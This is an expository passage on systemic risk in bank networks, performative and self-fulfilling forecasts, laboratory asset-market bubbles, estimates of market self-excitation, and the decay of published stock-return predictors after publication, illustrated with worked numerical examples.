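where p₀ is the price before the sales, s is the share of the asset that banks have sold, and a is the strength of the price impact. Suppose the bank sells 45 of a bond with 900 in circulation, and a is 0.4. It sells 5% of the bonds, so the price falls by 2%. For simplicity, suppose it receives the full 45 before the price moves.

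A second bank has no bad borrowers and no dealings with the first, but all its assets of 100 are in the same bond. Its capital is 10 and its target leverage is 10. The 2% fall reduces its assets to 98 and its capital to 8, so to return to its target leverage it must sell 98 − 10 × 8 = 18. This lowers the price by roughly another 0.8%, and both banks lose again on any bonds they still hold. Here the sales shrink each round. If banks with the same leverage had together held more than 250 of the bonds instead of 100, the sales would at first have grown.

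The result also depends on when banks sell. After the 2% fall, the second bank's leverage is 12.25. If it sold only after passing a regulatory limit of, say, 15, it would sell nothing and the contagion would stop there. Caccioli and colleagues describe a study of 51 European banks in which Rama Cont and Eric Schaanning compared this rule with selling to keep leverage at a constant target. The two rules gave significantly different losses. Cont and Schaanning also found that many pairs of banks with no assets in common were still connected indirectly, because both shared assets with a third bank.

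### When links help and when they harm

Links between banks also let them share losses. In 2000 Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale compared patterns of lending among four banks. They found that the system was much more stable if every bank had claims on all the others than if each had claims on only one neighbour.

Suppose one of the four banks fails and leaves 12 unpaid, and each of the others has capital of 5. If the failed bank borrowed equally from the other three, each loses 4 and survives. If it borrowed from only one, that lender loses 12 and fails, and may then bring down its own lender. But if the failed bank leaves 18 unpaid, three equal lenders each lose 6 and fail. Fewer banks would then have failed if the four had been split into two separate pairs, because only the failed bank's partner would have gone down with it.

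Hüser's survey, *Too Interconnected to Fail*, reports work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a fully connected network copes better than a less connected one with small shocks but worse with large ones. Hüser finds no consensus on whether full connection reduces contagion overall, partly because researchers have assumed different networks and shocks.

Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia studied large networks with random links. In the simplest version of their model, each bank divides its lending equally among its borrowers and recovers nothing from those that default. Bank i fails if

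φᵢ > Kᵢ/Aᵢ

where φᵢ is the fraction of its borrowers that have defaulted, Kᵢ is its capital, and Aᵢ is its total lending to other banks. Suppose it has capital of 18 and has lent 100. With five borrowers, a single default costs it 20 and it fails. With six, a single default costs it about 17 and it survives, but a second would bring it down.

If banks have very few links, a failure can reach only a few of them, and if they have many, each can absorb the default of any one borrower. Between these extremes, there are enough links for failures to spread and many banks are still vulnerable to a single default, so even a tiny fraction of initial failures can bring down much of the system.

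Adding links can make a network less stable. Bardoscia and colleagues showed this with DebtRank by starting from a stable network without loops and adding links at random, while keeping each bank's total lending constant. Banks became more diversified on average, but the new links formed loops that could make the whole network unstable.

### Guessing who owes whom

All these calculations need data on individual loans or holdings. Usually only the two banks involved in a loan know about it. Upper notes that supervisors in some countries, including Italy, Hungary and Mexico, collect fairly complete records, but that others see only the largest loans or omit items such as derivatives. Researchers often know only the total each bank has lent to all other banks and the total it has borrowed from them. For 50 banks, the table of who lent how much to whom has 2,500 entries. The totals provide 100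 numbers, and the 50 entries for banks lending to themselves are zero, which leaves about 2,350 unknowns.

Researchers usually estimate the missing loans with maximum entropy, which spreads lending as evenly as the banks' totals allow. The first estimate of bank i's loan to bank j is i's total lending times j's total borrowing, divided by all lending in the system. An algorithm then removes any loans from banks to themselves and adjusts the rest to restore the totals. In the resulting network, almost every bank lends to every other, whereas real banks deal with only some other banks, and small banks often deal only with large ones.

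Estimating individual loans from banks' total lending and borrowing can make contagion look either too weak or too strong. Suppose A has lent 10 to C, and B has lent 10 to D. A researcher who sees only the totals would estimate that A and B have each lent 5 to C and 5 to D. If A and B each have capital of 4 and C fails without repaying anything, the estimate shows both A and B failing, when only A would. If they each have capital of 6, the estimate shows both surviving, when A would still fail.

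| Share of the loan that lenders lose | Lenders that really fail | Lenders that fail in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | none |
| 100% | A | A and B |

Mistrulli (2007), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, found the same pattern in real data. He had data on the actual loans between all Italian banks and compared simulations on the true network with simulations on its maximum-entropy reconstruction. The reconstruction tended to underestimate contagion. According to Upper, it did so when lenders lost a small share of each loan, but it overestimated contagion when they lost a large share. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by always adjusting results upwards.

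Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, suggest a second reconstruction that concentrates lending in as few links as possible. They find that it overestimates contagion while maximum entropy underestimates it, so the two together give a range. But Mistrulli's results show that maximum entropy can also overestimate contagion, so it does not always give a lower bound.

How much the reconstruction matters depends partly on the research question. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* compares reconstructed and actual networks using data from an electronic market for loans between banks, and finds that their total risk is usually compatible, with some significant differences. Zedda (2014), in *The determinants of interbank contagion*, tested banks from four European countries and found that changing the pattern of loans had little effect on the central estimate of contagion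 but significantly changed its margin of error, especially where contagion was strong.

Modelers may also learn little about one type of contract from data on another. Bargigli, di Iasio and colleagues (2013) separated loans between Italian banks by length and by whether the borrower had pledged collateral. A link between two banks in one category did not reliably predict a link between them in another.

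### Small errors in the contracts

Even a complete list of contracts would leave some quantities uncertain, such as how much lenders will recover from a failed bank. In 2016 Battiston and four co-authors showed that small errors in such quantities can produce large errors in the estimated probability that a whole system fails. *PNAS Publication* (2016), a summary from Battiston's research centre, FINEXUS, uses this result to explain why complex networks make it harder for regulators to assess risk.

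Battiston (2020), in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, works through the case of three identical banks with independent outside losses. Let q be the probability that a bank fails if it has no failed borrowers, and p the higher probability that it fails if its borrowers have failed. Only p depends on how much lenders recover. The probability that all three banks fail is then:

- pq² in a star, where one bank has lent to the other two;
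- p²q in a chain, where A has lent to B and B has lent to C;
- p³ in a ring, where C has also lent to A.

Suppose p is really 20%, but a supervisor slightly underestimates what lenders will recover and estimates p at 22%. This 10% error makes the estimated probability of total failure 10% too high in the star, 21% in the chain and 33% in the ring. In a ring of ten banks, the same error would make the estimate about 160% too high. Battiston also shows that errors about the pattern of links can have large effects, and a supervisor using a reconstructed network may make both kinds of error at once.

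## Why can a forecast change the price it forecasts?

A supervisor who estimates that a bank has a 20% chance of failing normally keeps the number private. If depositors saw it, many might withdraw their money, and the bank could fail because of the estimate. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) describes an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads in 1932. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and because no bank can repay everyone at once, the rumour comes true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In astronomy, by contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

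A forecast can also fail because people react to it, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which prompts health measures that slow the spread. The forecast then looks wrong, even if it correctly described what would have happened without the measures. By contrast, the rumour about the bank looks right, although the bank would have survived for years without it. In both cases, comparing the forecast with the outcome tests the forecast and people's reaction to it together.

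### Guessing what others will guess

According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. He also made the stronger claim that the idea of perfect foresight is self-contradictory, according to *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money.

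His example was Sherlock Holmes, who flees from London to Dover by train with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can get off early at Canterbury, and should if he expects Moriarty to go to Dover. But Moriarty can work this out and go to Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Whenever one man predicts what the other will do, he has a reason to change his own plan, which gives the other a reason to change his.

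Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published a solution in 1944 in which each man should choose at random, with the right probabilities. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) summarises it. They valued Holmes's capture at 100 to Moriarty, his escape through Dover at −50, and a draw, with Holmes at Canterbury and Moriarty at Dover, at 0. Moriarty should then go to Dover with a probability of 60%, which gives him an average of 40 whatever Holmes does. Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. An observer who knows these probabilities can correctly forecast that Moriarty will catch Holmes 48% of the time, but not what will happen on a particular journey.

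### Prices that alter values

The investor George Soros built a theory of markets on this kind of circularity. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) starts from the premises that people's views of the world are always partly wrong, which he calls fallibility, and that those views change the world through people's actions, which he calls reflexivity. Thinking therefore has a cognitive function, understanding events, and a manipulative function, influencing them. In *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, Davis (2013) considers the two feedback loops connecting these functions to be Soros's important analytical contribution.

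Soros also emphasises that a wrong price can change fundamental value itself, as when a company issues shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company has assets worth 1,000 and 100 shares, so each share is worth 10, but enthusiastic investors pay 20. The company sells 50 new shares at that price and raises 1,000. It now has assets of 2,000 and 150 shares, each worth about 13.33. The inflated price has raised fundamental value by a third, at the expense of the new shareholders. An analyst who had correctly valued the shares at 10 and expected the price to return there would now be wrong even if the price fell to fundamental value. In the simulated markets described earlier, by contrast, fundamental value either stayed constant or changed for reasons unrelated to trading.

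In a property boom, easy credit raises house prices, but lenders treat the value of a house as independent of how much they lend. Higher prices reduce defaults, which encourages lenders to relax their standards and lend more. This is positive feedback, which reinforces a change. When lending contracts, borrowers have to sell, and the feedback works in reverse. Soros thinks that negative feedback, which counteracts changes, is more common, but that positive feedback produces the large moves.

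Critics have told Soros that he is stating the obvious. He agrees up to a point, but replies that economists have ignored it. His theory is hard to test because nobody can observe investors' beliefs directly. Two situations with identical prices and profits may involve very different beliefs, so researchers can't repeat the same test. Soros also allows negative feedback to end a boom at any stage and doesn't specify when a trend will reverse, so the theory is consistent with a boom that continues, fades or ends in a crash. The philosopher Karl Popper required scientific theories to be open to refutation, and Soros concedes that by this standard both his theory and its mainstream rival are pseudo-scientific.

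Soros still claims that his theory gives better predictions, citing his success as an investor and his anticipation of the 2008 crisis. His trading record is weak evidence for the theory, because it doesn't show how much of his success came from the theory rather than from his skill, his luck or the other information he used. A fairer test would need a model that specifies how strongly prices affect fundamental value, and Soros accepts that much depends on whether anyone can build one.

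### When policy changes the pattern

Economists use past data to predict the effects of new policies, but people may behave differently once a policy changes. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976, made this objection to the large statistical models that governments then used. One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. In a simplified version,

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

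Businesses produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each business mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and everyone expects inflation of 2%. In years when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above normal, and in years when it is zero, output is 1% below. An economist who fits a line to these data will conclude that each extra point of inflation adds 0.5% to output, so permanent inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But people would come to expect 6%, and without the surprise, output would return to normal.

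Lucas thought this problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors. But if a government announces a temporary tax, people may immediately start spending a larger share of their remaining income because they expect the tax to end. Lucas considered the problem fundamental when forecasting what would happen under a new policy. He thought economists might be able to forecast the response if the government followed a stated rule that people understood, but not if it made a series of unexplained decisions. Keynesian economists tried to test for such shifts in behaviour and generally explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s in other ways.

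The same objection applies to an agent-based model if the modeller estimates its trading rules under one policy and then simulates another. Letting traders switch rules helps, but the modeller must still assume that the way they switch stays the same under the new policy.

### A forecast that survives publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that reactions to a forecast need not make it wrong. They wrote the outcome p as a function of the public forecast P, p = R(P), and looked for a fixed point, which is a forecast P* for which R(P*) = P* (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*).

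Suppose the forecast P and the outcome p can be anything from 0 to 200, and

p = 60 + 0.5P

If the forecaster publishes 100, the outcome is 110, and if they publish 140, it is 130. The forecast comes true when p equals P. Then 0.5P = 60, so P = 120.

Some forecast will match its outcome even if the response to forecasts is curved, as long as it has no jumps. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 200, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

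If the price jumps in response to a small change in the forecast, there may be no forecast that matches the resulting price. Suppose the price will be 130 after any forecast below 120, but many investors will sell if the forecast is 120 or higher, which reduces the price to 110.

| Published forecast | Outcome without a jump | Outcome with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 130 |
| 110 | 115 | 130 |
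| 119 | 119.5 | 130 |
| 120 | 120 | 110 |
| 130 | 125 | 110 |
| 140 | 130 | 110 |

With the jump, no single published number comes true. Forecasts below 120 are too low, and forecasts of 120 or more are too high.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in public forecasting, as in private forecasting, is understanding the economy well enough. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the price p is 60 plus half the price people expect, and they would expect 100 without a forecast. If they fully believe the forecaster, the correct forecast is 120. If they give the forecast only half the weight, their expectation is halfway between it and 100, and the correct forecast is about 113. A forecaster who published 120 would then see a price of 115. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*,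 modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Machine-learning researchers have revived the subject under the name "performative prediction", meaning predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give share-price forecasts as one example in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Another is a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They studied what happens if a forecaster repeatedly refits a model to data that the previous version helped produce. In the example without a jump, this amounts to publishing the last outcome as the next forecast. Starting from 100, the forecasts are 110, 115 and 117.5, and the distance to 120 halves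 each time.

This process may not reach the solution. If p were 300 − 1.5P over the relevant range, 120 would still be correct, but a forecaster who started at 110 would get outcomes of 135, 97.5 and about 154. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) applies this idea to forecasters who choose at random among several models.

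A forecaster can also get around the jump by randomising. Suppose the forecaster publishes 119.9 half the time and 120 the other half. The outcomes are 130 and 110, which average 120, almost the same as the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass many such tests however people respond, provided the outcomes stay within fixed limits. But matching the average is a weak test, because every forecast in this example misses by about 10.

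Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast, one in which events forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time, can be useless. Suppose depositors react so strongly to forecasts of a bank run that the probability of a run becomes whatever the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated but can't tell the years with runs from the years without. A forecaster who always says 0% is also perfectly calibrated, never makes an error, and prevents every run.

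### Why the profit disappears

Unlike a forecast of disease, a forecast of a market price gives people an immediate way to make money. Suppose a share trades at 100, and a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that it will trade at 110 tomorrow. Nobody who believes this will sell for much less than 110 today, so the price rises almost at once. If the price is 110 tomorrow, the forecast was right, but anyone who bought after the announcement made almost nothing. If investors are only half convinced, the price might rise to 105, and anyone who bought then would gain 5 if the forecast proved right.

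A public forecast of a price can come true, but a public forecast of an unusually large profit tends to eliminate that profit. Only the expected return that investors require for waiting and taking risk can persist.

Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965 and reprinted in 2015, turned this idea into a theorem. Let X be what an asset will finally be worth, and let Eₜ[X] be the best forecast of X from the information available at time t. If we ignore interest and risk, and the price always equals this forecast, then

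Eₜ[price at t+1] = Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[X]] = Eₜ[X] = price at t

Traders' best estimate of what they will forecast tomorrow is their forecast today. If they already knew that tomorrow's news would make them more optimistic, they would be more optimistic today.

Suppose a wheat contract will be worth 120 if the harvest is poor and 80 if it is good, and the two are equally likely. Its price today is 100. Tomorrow a weather report will either raise the probability of a poor harvest to 70% or lower it to 30%, with equal chances. The price will then be 108 or 92. The average is 100, so nobody can profit by predicting the direction, although everyone knows that the price will move by 8.

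The theorem explains why a random walk is the usual benchmark for prices. It assumes that prices equal the best forecast, so it cannot show that real prices do. Uncorrelated price changes are not proof either, because Franke and Westerhoff's nearly random traders also produce them.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz identified a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly efficient market. If prices already reflected all information, traders could earn nothing from research. They would stop paying for it, and prices would no longer reflect what research could reveal.

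Suppose a share is worth either 110 or 90, and finding out which costs a trader 2 for every share traded. At a price of 100, the research is very profitable. As more traders do it, their trading pushes the price up to 108 or down to 92, where the remaining profit just covers the cost. But if this always happened, everyone else could infer the share's value from its price for free, trade on it and remove the remaining profit. For research to stay profitable, some people must trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, which makes that value harder to infer from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz called the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices reveal only some of what researchers know, and researchers cover their costs by trading on the rest.

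Their argument allows for profitable forecasts, but mainly by forecasters who have information or methods that others would have to pay to match. An agent-based model that anyone could download and run on free data would not keep such an advantage for long.

### A bar on Thursday nights

Forecasts can also fail because too many people share them. W. Brian Arthur, one of the designers of the Santa Fe market, published an example in 1994, named after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. Each Thursday, 100 people decide separately whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people go, and would otherwise rather stay at home. If they all believe a forecast of 40, all 100 go. If they all believe a forecast of 80, nobody goes. No shared forecast can be right, because any forecast below 60 brings everyone to the bar and any forecast of 60 or more keeps everyone at home.

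Arthur simulated people who used different forecasting rules. One rule might forecast the same attendance as last week, and another the average of the last four weeks. As in the Santa Fe market, people relied on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60. People went to the bar when their rule forecast low attendance, so that rule became less accurate if too many people adopted it.

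If each person went with a probability of 60%, attendance would also average 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. As with Holmes and Moriarty, an observer could forecast both numbers, but nobody could use them to pick a quiet Thursday.

In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified El Farol into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. If all the players follow the same forecast, they choose the same side and lose. When many players rely on a few rules, they tend to crowd onto the same side, and the numbers on each side can vary more than if everyone tossed a coin.

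Real trading only partly resembles this game. Buying when everyone else does is expensive, but buying just before them is profitable, so a trend follower can gain for a while by being on the popular side. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing a quiet road, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Palacio-Vera finds that if there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast can come true just because people believe it.

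### Returns, volatility and slower changes

The efficient-market argument applies most strongly to public forecasts of returns on easily traded assets. A fund that keeps its forecast secret may profit from it for longer, but its orders gradually move the price and may reveal what it knows.

Volatility is different because competition for profit does not force a forecast of it to be wrong. Investors can trade on a volatility forecast by buying options that gain value when prices move a long way in either direction. If everyone believes that next week will be turbulent, these options become more expensive until buying them is no longer unusually profitable. But the week can still be turbulent, just as the wheat price in the example will move by 8 even though everybody expects it. The forecast may also affect volatility, because investors who expect turbulence might sell shares to reduce their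 risk and so add to the turbulence.

Traders can't buy next year's GDP at today's level, so they can't eliminate a forecast rise by bidding up the price now. Companies may hire fewer people after a gloomy forecast, but many of their plans and contracts are already in place. If each percentage point in a growth forecast changed actual growth by 0.05 points, a forecast that was two points too high would raise growth by only 0.1 points. The forecast would be wrong because of poor data, a poor model or other ordinary problems.

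Investors' reactions are especially likely to make a crash forecast wrong if it includes a date. If investors believed that share prices would fall by 20% next Friday, they would sell today, and the fall would come early. A warning that banks have too little capital gives investors no date to trade on, but it can still change the outcome. If banks respond by raising more capital, they may prevent the crisis, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

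## How strong is feedback in experiments and in market data?

The examples in the previous section assumed how strongly people respond to a forecast. Economists can observe the response in learning-to-forecast experiments, in which participants predict a price that depends on their own predictions. A typical market has six to ten participants and runs for 40 to 65 periods, according to *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024). Participants submit only forecasts. A computer turns their average forecast into a price, and more accurate forecasters earn more.

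### Reversing the direction of feedback

In 2003, researchers in Amsterdam divided 78 participants into 13 markets of six, as Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) report in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*. Some markets had negative feedback, as in farming, where growers who expect a high price produce more and so lower it. The others had positive feedback, as in share trading, where investors who expect a high price buy and so raise it. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"*, gives the two price rules:

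- Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise
- Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast) + noise

Under both rules, an average forecast of 60 produces a price of 60, apart from the noise. Raising the average forecast by one point lowers the price by 0.95 points with negative feedback and raises it by the same amount with positive feedback.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, found that prices quickly converged to equilibrium when feedback was negative. When it was positive, prices were likely to fluctuate widely and depart from fundamental value for long periods. Suppose the fundamental value is 60 and everyone forecasts 70. With negative feedback, the price is about 50.5, so everyone misses by nearly 20 and has to revise their forecast. With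 positive feedback, the price is about 69.5, so everyone is almost right and has little reason to go back to 60.

Because the two rules differ only in the direction of feedback, the experiment is good evidence that the direction caused the difference. But the researchers set the feedback strength of 0.95 themselves, so the experiment shows how people behave at that strength, not how strong feedback is in a real market. In *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, Evans, Hommes and colleagues varied the strength by changing how far ahead participants had to forecast. In their theory, a shorter horizon means stronger feedback and more volatile prices, and the results from their laboratory markets were consistent with this.

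### Bubbles that cost everyone money

An asset experiment that Hommes and co-authors published in 2008 produced bubbles in most of its markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study that repeats the experiment with language models, describes the design. Six participants advise pension funds for 50 periods, and the price is

price now = (average forecast of next price + average dividend) / (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate. With a dividend of 3 and interest of 5%, this is the same as the positive-feedback rule above. However, participants must forecast the next period's price before they know the current one, so they look two periods ahead.

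This makes trend following more powerful. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 62, and everyone expects it to keep rising by 2 a period. They forecast 66 for two periods ahead, which makes the next price (66 + 3)/1.05, or 65.7. The price has now risen by 3.7 instead of 2. If everyone extrapolates this larger rise, the following prices are 72.5 and 84.9. The price therefore rises by 6%, then 10%, then 17%, although fundamental value is still 60.

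Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012) found in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* that laboratory bubbles tended to grow at an increasing percentage rate. Participants kept raising their already over-optimistic expectations based on past prices.

They did not profit from this. Payments in the 2008 experiment fell with the square of the forecast error and reached zero for errors above 7. In the example, the forecast of 66 is off by 6.5 from the actual price of 72.5, and the next forecast is off by almost 12. Everyone would have earned more if all six had forecast 60, but anyone who forecast 60 alone during the bubble would have been off by even more than the others.

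Larger groups do not average these mistakes away. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (2020), Bao, Hennequin and colleagues describe seven markets with 21 to 32 participants each. Six had large bubbles, which emerged faster than in smaller groups. In *Experience does not eliminate bubbles* (2021), Kopányi-Peuker and Weber repeated each market three times, and bubbles still formed after participants had gained experience.

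Simple rules can still predict much of what participants do. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, studied earlier experimental asset markets in which the price slowly approached a stable level, kept oscillating, or oscillated and then settled down. They explained all three patterns with a switching model like Brock and Hommes's, in which participants favour the forecasting rules that have recently been most accurate. The model predicted better out of sample than rational expectations or any single rule applied to everyone.

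Rational expectations are a weak benchmark here, because they imply a price near fundamental value even when the market is visibly oscillating. The experiments also suggest a limit on longer forecasts, because the same setting produced all three patterns, and a forecaster who knew the price rule would not have known which pattern a new group would follow.

### Price moves that trigger others

Researchers can't set the strength of feedback in a real market, but they can look for signs of it in the timing of price changes. Many use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. One of its early uses was to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. For a market, the expected rate of price moves at time t is

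rate(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

Here μ is the rate of moves that come from outside the market, such as reactions to news. The times of earlier moves are t₁, t₂ and so on, and φ describes how the influence of each one fades.

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further moves that one move directly triggers. If n is 0.7, then 100 moves caused by news trigger 70 others, which trigger 49, which trigger about 34, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.7), or about 333 moves. Earlier moves triggered about 233 of these, or 70%, so n is also the share of moves that the market itself generated. At 0.95, the same 100 news-driven moves lead to a total of 2,000, and at 0.99 to 10,000. If n exceeds 1, activity can grow without limit. Researchers call a market with n equal to 1 critical.

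Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied this model to E-mini futures, heavily traded contracts on the S&P 500 share index, in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*. They analysed 24 million price changes from 1998 to 2010 in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The estimated branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The rise coincided with the growth of automated trading. The high estimates disappeared when Filimonov and Sornette kept the number of price changes each day but randomised their times, so busier markets alone don't explain the rise.

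They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, share prices fell after a ratings agency downgraded Greek debt, and the branching ratio stayed normal. On 6 May, during the "flash crash", the ratio rose from about 0.72 to 0.95. Fifteen minutes before the peak, it had already passed a level that 95% of readings stay below. The contrast fits the idea that news caused the April fall and feedback drove the May one. The early rise is weak evidence of a usable warning, however, because with a reading every five minutes, a threshold that 5% of readings pass would produce about four alarms per trading day.

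### Is the market always close to critical?

In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) studied the same contract and found a branching ratio close to 1 in every two-month period from 1998 to 2011. They argued that feedback had become faster but not stronger.

The disagreement comes largely from φ. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence of each move fades exponentially, so that little remains after a short time. Hardiman and colleagues found a much slower decline. At the rate they estimated for short delays, about a third of the triggered moves come more than 30 minutes later if the fastest reactions take one second, but only about a sixth do if the fastest reactions take a hundredth of a second. A method that analyzes 30 minutes of data at a time will therefore find more feedback as traders speed up, even if the total never changes.

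Hardiman and colleagues tested this explanation by creating artificial data with a branching ratio of exactly 1 and reactions that became faster over the years. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones. Filimonov and Sornette had warned that short windows probably made their estimates too low.

Longer windows have the opposite problem, because news may arrive at different rates during them. A shortcut for estimating the branching ratio shows why this matters. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) introduces an estimate that does not depend on the shape of φ. It uses the number of moves in each window:

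n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If moves arrive independently at a constant rate, the mean equals the variance and n is zero. Now suppose that no move triggers another, but half the windows have heavy news and average 150 moves, while the other half have light news and average 50. The overall mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives a branching ratio of 0.8, even though the extra variance comes entirely from changes in the news.

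Filimonov and Sornette raised a similar objection in a 2015 paper, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They showed that fitting the model to independent events whose rate occasionally shifts can give a ratio near 1 when the true value is zero. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the regular daily cycle in trading but otherwise assumed a constant rate of outside events in each two-month period. In 2019, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette let this rate vary and rejected the hypothesis that the markets they studied were critical.

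The evidence for some self-triggering is strong, but the estimated branching ratio depends on how the analyst models news. That is a serious problem for prediction because small differences in the ratio matter a lot when it is near 1. The model also doesn't distinguish between possible reasons one move follows another, such as traders copying each other or one investor splitting a large order into many small ones.

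Even so, strong feedback can leave volatility fairly predictable over short periods, because each burst of price moves makes further moves likely soon afterwards. Filimonov and Sornette's model can't forecast whether prices will rise or fall, since it treats both alike.

### What happens when a pattern becomes public

Feedback can also remove a pattern. Academic journals have published hundreds of return predictors, company characteristics that forecast which shares will do better than others. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. Researchers usually test a predictor with a long-short portfolio, which buys the shares ranked highest and bets against those ranked lowest.

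McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month during the years covered by the original studies. Compared with that return, it earned 26% less between the end of those years and publication, and 58% less after publication.

McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of the data and publication, which averaged 56 months, to separate two causes of the fall in returns. If researchers test many characteristics and publish the best, some will have predicted returns only by luck. Those should stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has published the result. The 26% fall during the gap is an upper limit on this effect, because some investors may already have been trading on drafts of the papers. McLean and Pontiff attributed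 the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the predictor from its publication.

Trading records support this explanation. Trading volume in the relevant shares was about 19% higher after publication. Short sellers, who profit when a price falls, had already bet more heavily against the shares that the predictors ranked lowest, and after publication the gap roughly tripled. Returns also fell less for predictors that relied on shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

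The size of the statistical bias is less certain. Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, used only the original sample periods of 156 portfolios and estimated that bias had inflated returns by about 12%. If so, more of the decline could be due to trading. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that signs of overfitting, such as complicated formulas and sensitivity to a few extreme returns, helped predict which strategies would decline most. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a strategy added little to the prediction.

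A more direct challenge comes from predictors found without academic papers. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to search 29,000 ratios of accounting figures for ones that had predicted returns in the same years as the published studies. After those years, the ratios it found kept 51% of their returns, and the published predictors kept 53%. Publishing a particular paper can't be the whole reason for the decline, because the predictors found by mechanical search faded about as much.

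Returns may have fallen for all such strategies at about the same time, as computers and cheaper trading helped investors find and exploit them. When Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann allowed for a general fall after 2004, most published predictors showed no further decline at the end of their original samples. McLean and Pontiff had earlier compared predictors with one another in the same month, which removes any change that affects them all, and still found a 53% fall after publication. The decline is well established, but researchers don't yet know how much of it publication caused.

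### Weaker feedback outside the United States

Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. The average US return fell by 62%, while the estimates for groups of other countries ranged from a 19% fall to a 42% rise. Investors in other countries can read the same journals, so publication alone does not seem to remove these patterns.

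The foreign results are also evidence against luck as the main explanation for the original findings. Most of the predictors came from US data, yet their later returns in major foreign markets were about two thirds of their original US returns.

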